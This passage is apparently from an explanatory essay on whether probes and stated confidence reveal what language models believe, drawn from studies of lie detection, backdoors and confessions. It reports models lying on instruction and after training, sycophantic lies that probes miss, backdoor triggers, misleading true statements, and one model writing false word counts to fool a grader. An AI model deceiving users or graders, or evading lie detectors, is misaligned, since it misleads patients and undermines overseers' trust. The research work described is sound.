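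A probe can do the same thing to a model. It is trained to output accurate probabilities, whether or not they match the model's own confidence. If the activations show strong assent to a class of answers that are right only 30% of the time, the probe will learn to output 30% for them. That is the correct number for a user, but the model may have no doubt about those answers.

Probes can also learn something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a well-known truth probe on LLaMA 30B. Using the model's last layer, the probe correctly classified 83% of statements about scientific facts, but only 41% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding negated statements on another subject to its training raised this only to 53%. The probe may have learned a property like "true and contains no negation". Properties such as "commonly believed"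 would also fit most training sets, because developers can only label statements whose truth is settled. A probe that had learned "commonly believed" would give a high score to a popular myth about painkillers.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a claim doesn't change the reading and negating the claim reverses it. It should be uniform, meaning that the same method of reading it works across subjects. And the model should use it, so that altering it changes what the model writes in the expected way.

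Companies would normally test a confidence probe only for accuracy. The evidence on the other standards is mixed. Azizian and colleagues found poor transfer between subjects, which counts against uniformity, and the medical probe gave a correct negated statement a score near zero, which counts against coherence. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) reports better results for large models. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behavior, and training on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, though coherence was only moderate.

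Another approach is to infer beliefs from behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models act coherently when screening for kidney disease, playing the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It concludes that "belief" is a useful idea for predicting what highly capable models will do. Even so, a probe may not measure those beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

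If a model says it is 95% confident but its internals indicate 60%, the gap is evidence that the stated number is too high, but not yet that the model is hiding anything.

### When a model gives a false answer on purpose

The stated number may express a model's commitment to an answer rather than an estimate of whether the answer is correct. Kumaran found that the number follows the model's readiness to stand by an answer more closely than it follows correctness. A barrister who tells a court she is confident in her client's case is announcing that she will argue it, and nobody accuses her of misstating the odds. If the model's 95% means something similar, it isn't a lie, but it will still mislead a patient who reads it as a probability.

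In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had the model rate separately, after each answer, how likely the answer was to be factually correct (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). When they told Qwen3-32B to give false answers that seemed honest, its commitment on one benchmark averaged 0.44 and its belief 0.07. Telling it to report the highest confidence it could justify raised average commitment to 0.85, while belief was 0.05.

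The two ratings also diverged when nobody had asked for a false answer. The researchers gave Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash scenarios with conflicting incentives and had another model flag deceptive replies. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, commitment was on average higher than belief in the flagged replies and lower than belief in the others. Low stated belief identified flagged replies with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88. This may partly be ordinary error detection, since the flagging model had the reference answers and rarely flagged a reply that matched them.

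So asking a model the right question can sometimes reveal that its answer is false, which is another reason to keep collecting stated confidence even when users don't see it. The wording of the question doesn't guarantee this, though, because Kumaran had also asked his models how likely their answers were to be correct. Commitment also persuades people. When Asad and colleagues showed human judges two deceptive replies to the same prompt, the judges said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons.

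The method failed on some models with a backdoor, which were trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger. When the trigger was a female name, a Gemma model rated its belief in its false answers at 0.84, and a Qwen model rated its belief at 0.87. Both behaved as if they believed those answers. If they did, training had turned what looks like a lie into an honest mistake, and asking the models wouldn't reveal it.

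### Lies that probes miss

A probe might do better than asking, since it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this by training linear probes to detect falsehoods about definitions, the world, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

The researchers then tested sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. The model first answered a science or maths question normally. It then got the same question from a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and favored a particular answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth barely detected these lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The probes did equally badly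 when the model was told to play a dishonest person, which made true statements the unexpected ones.

Post-training seems to be part of the cause. The researchers used probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth to compare the base and chat versions of two Llama models. The probes' AUROC on sycophantic lies was 0.74 in both base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat models. The training that makes a chatbot agreeable may also move its sycophantic lies to a part of the activation space that an ordinary probe doesn't measure.

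Some of these "lies" may be sincere. A mathematician saying the answer is A is evidence for A, so a model that changes its answer to agree may also have changed its estimate. In that case, a probe that doesn't react would be right. But if the woman with the painkiller writes "my sister's a nurse and she says it's fine" and the chatbot drops a correct warning to agree with her, the display should show a low score. These results give little reason to expect that it would.

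A probe trained on all the sets together, including the sycophantic lies, did about as well on each set as the best specialized probe. So the model's internals do contain the information, but the developer has to know which kinds of lie to include in the training data. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds.

They also found a better explanation of why probes transfer badly. The activations in their data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so ordinary cosine similarity mostly compares two probes in dimensions that hardly affect any score. Their version weights the comparison by how much the activations vary:

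similarity = (w₁·Σw₂) / √((w₁·Σw₁) × (w₂·Σw₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It requires a second probe fitted to the new kind of statement, so a company can use it to explain a failure but not to predict failures on lies the company hasn't collected.

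When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B along the direction shared by all kinds of truth, the model became slightly worse at favoring right answers, while steering it along most of the specialized directions made it slightly better. So by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, there is only weak reason to treat the shared direction as the model's belief, even though it detects the most kinds of lie.

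Training examples can also leave it unclear what a probe measures. In a game from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite number to a rival. The true number and the expected answer differ only when the model is talking to a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations may have learned to read either one.

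Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. The truth was still present in the model's activations during those conversations, and a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals detected it with an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, ranking nearly every pair backwards. An auditor using only that probe might have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the truth. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, and the prompt contained the secret number, so the probe may only have read a stored copy.

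A confidence probe can also miss dishonesty. The wrong answers in its training set usually come from ignorance, so it may learn to recognize ignorance instead of falsehood. It might then give a high score to a deliberate lie about a fact the model could easily have stated correctly.

Refitting a probe can hide the problem. Jayabahu also tested 14 instructions on a Llama model with unchanged weights. For one instruction, a newly fitted probe and an older frozen one both classified every ally conversation correctly, but on rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. A company that refits its probe after every update could pass its usual test each time without noticing such a reversal.

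Lies that a model learned in training are harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to lie. The models' chains of thought gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The researchers conclude that existing detectors can't support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying.

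Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, a chatbot could tell the woman that most people take these two drugs together without trouble. That might be true, and a truth probe could correctly score it at 97%, but it could still mislead her if she has kidney disease.

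### Would the company still repair the model?

Users mostly can't notice the problem now, although the critic's claim about complaints depends on their noticing it. Patients rarely learn whether an answer was right, and nobody can see from one conversation that answers stated at 95% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Developers find that out by checking thousands of answers, and they can keep doing so whatever the screen shows.

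How much a product conceals depends on how it uses the score. If it shows 55% beside the model's firm "yes", users see the contradiction and may well ask about it. If it deletes the model's "I'm 95% sure" and shows only 55%, users can't see that the model was overconfident. If it silently sends the question to a pharmacist, users see neither the score nor the overconfidence. The concealment objection is therefore strongest when the score is hidden, which is otherwise the safest way to use a weak probe.

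A hidden score does give the hospital a financial reason to make its chatbot more accurate, because the hospital pays a pharmacist for every low-scoring answer. But the score does little to make the chatbot more honest about its doubts, since teaching the model to say "I'm only 55% sure" wouldn't reduce that bill.

A company could show users the probe's score now and later release a model that states its own confidence more accurately. Probe-SD uses a probe to improve what the model says. Sarfati and colleagues trained a model to state calibrated confidence, and their maths probe still ranked its answers best.

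Whether it would bother is a matter of incentives, and publishing the confidence gap could help. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could see that one overstates its confidence on drug questions by 10 points and the other by 35, without waiting for anyone to come to harm. The average alone would be a poor guide, however. Suppose two models state 95% on every answer:

| Model | Internal estimates | Average gap | Answers where the internals point the other way |
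|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% on every answer | 35 points | None |
| Second | 95% on half, 25% on the other half | 35 points | Half |

The first model is overconfident, but the second may be giving answers that its internals contradict, which is much more worrying. A useful report would give the whole distribution of gaps and the accuracy of both confidence figures. Otherwise a company could bring the average gap to zero by training its model to say 60% every time. If the model is closed, outsiders would also have to trust the company's figures.

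Training the model against the probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to produce the readings that training rewards while behaving as before. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that this happened with probes that stayed fixed during training.

### Statements that have no score

The critic has a stronger case about everything else the model writes. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether their forecaster's written reasoning reflects the evidence behind its forecasts. They took 354 questions that came with news articles, removed one article at a time and ran the model again, which gave 1,303 comparisons. For each, they measured how far the stated probability moved and how much the reasoning changed beyond the normal variation between runs. If the reasoning gave the real grounds for a forecast, larger moves in the probability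 should come with larger changes in the reasoning.

Changes in the model's reasoning hardly tracked changes in its forecast, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The forecast moved by more than 5 points in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning didn't change beyond normal variation. The probe tracked the forecast much better. Changes in its score had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the stated probability, and in those 107 cases the score moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

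The comparison somewhat overstates the difference. The 0.57 also includes a second experiment. The researchers measured reasoning by overlap in words and characters, which can miss a small edit that reverses an argument. They also averaged only three replies per prompt, so some of the 5-point shifts may be due to chance.

In the second experiment, each of 489 prompts included a fake article. The model believed the article and cited it in 81% of cases, and believed it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. So the model was much more likely to mention misleading evidence it had been given than to say that real evidence was missing. That makes some sense, since a model can't easily mention an article that is no longer in its prompt.

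In these tests, the model's forecast agreed with its internals, though Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector. The mismatch was between the forecast and the reasons the model gave for it. When the researchers made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, with nearly the same confidence. Much of the written reasoning apparently comes after the model has settled on an answer. Even if a chatbot displayed perfectly calibrated confidence, its explanation could have little to do with how it reached its answer.

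OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report on its own conduct. When a system message asks for it, the model writes a second output, the confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admissions don't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model gains by admitting that it cheated.

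In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put false word counts after its sentences, apparently to fool whoever graded them, then admitted in the confession that it hadn't met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That seems to be a share of all runs, so if the model misbehaved in half of them, it failed to confess about 9% of its misbehavior.

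OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This suggests that confessions will help least with hallucinations, since a model that has learned a false fact about a drug doesn't know it is wrong. Confessions also don't prevent bad behavior. OpenAI presents them as a way to reveal it, and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

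A reader commenting on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong post, argues that if a model confesses that everything is fine, checking that claim can be as hard as checking the original answer. Training can reward honest confessions only where a person or another model can tell which ones are honest.

The painkiller chatbot's confession might reveal that it never opened the drug's leaflet, though it claimed to have checked it. A probe trained on right and wrong answers wouldn't be trained to detect that. If the chatbot read the leaflet but misunderstood it, the confession would probably mention no problem, and the hospital would have to rely on the probe or the pharmacist to catch the mistake.
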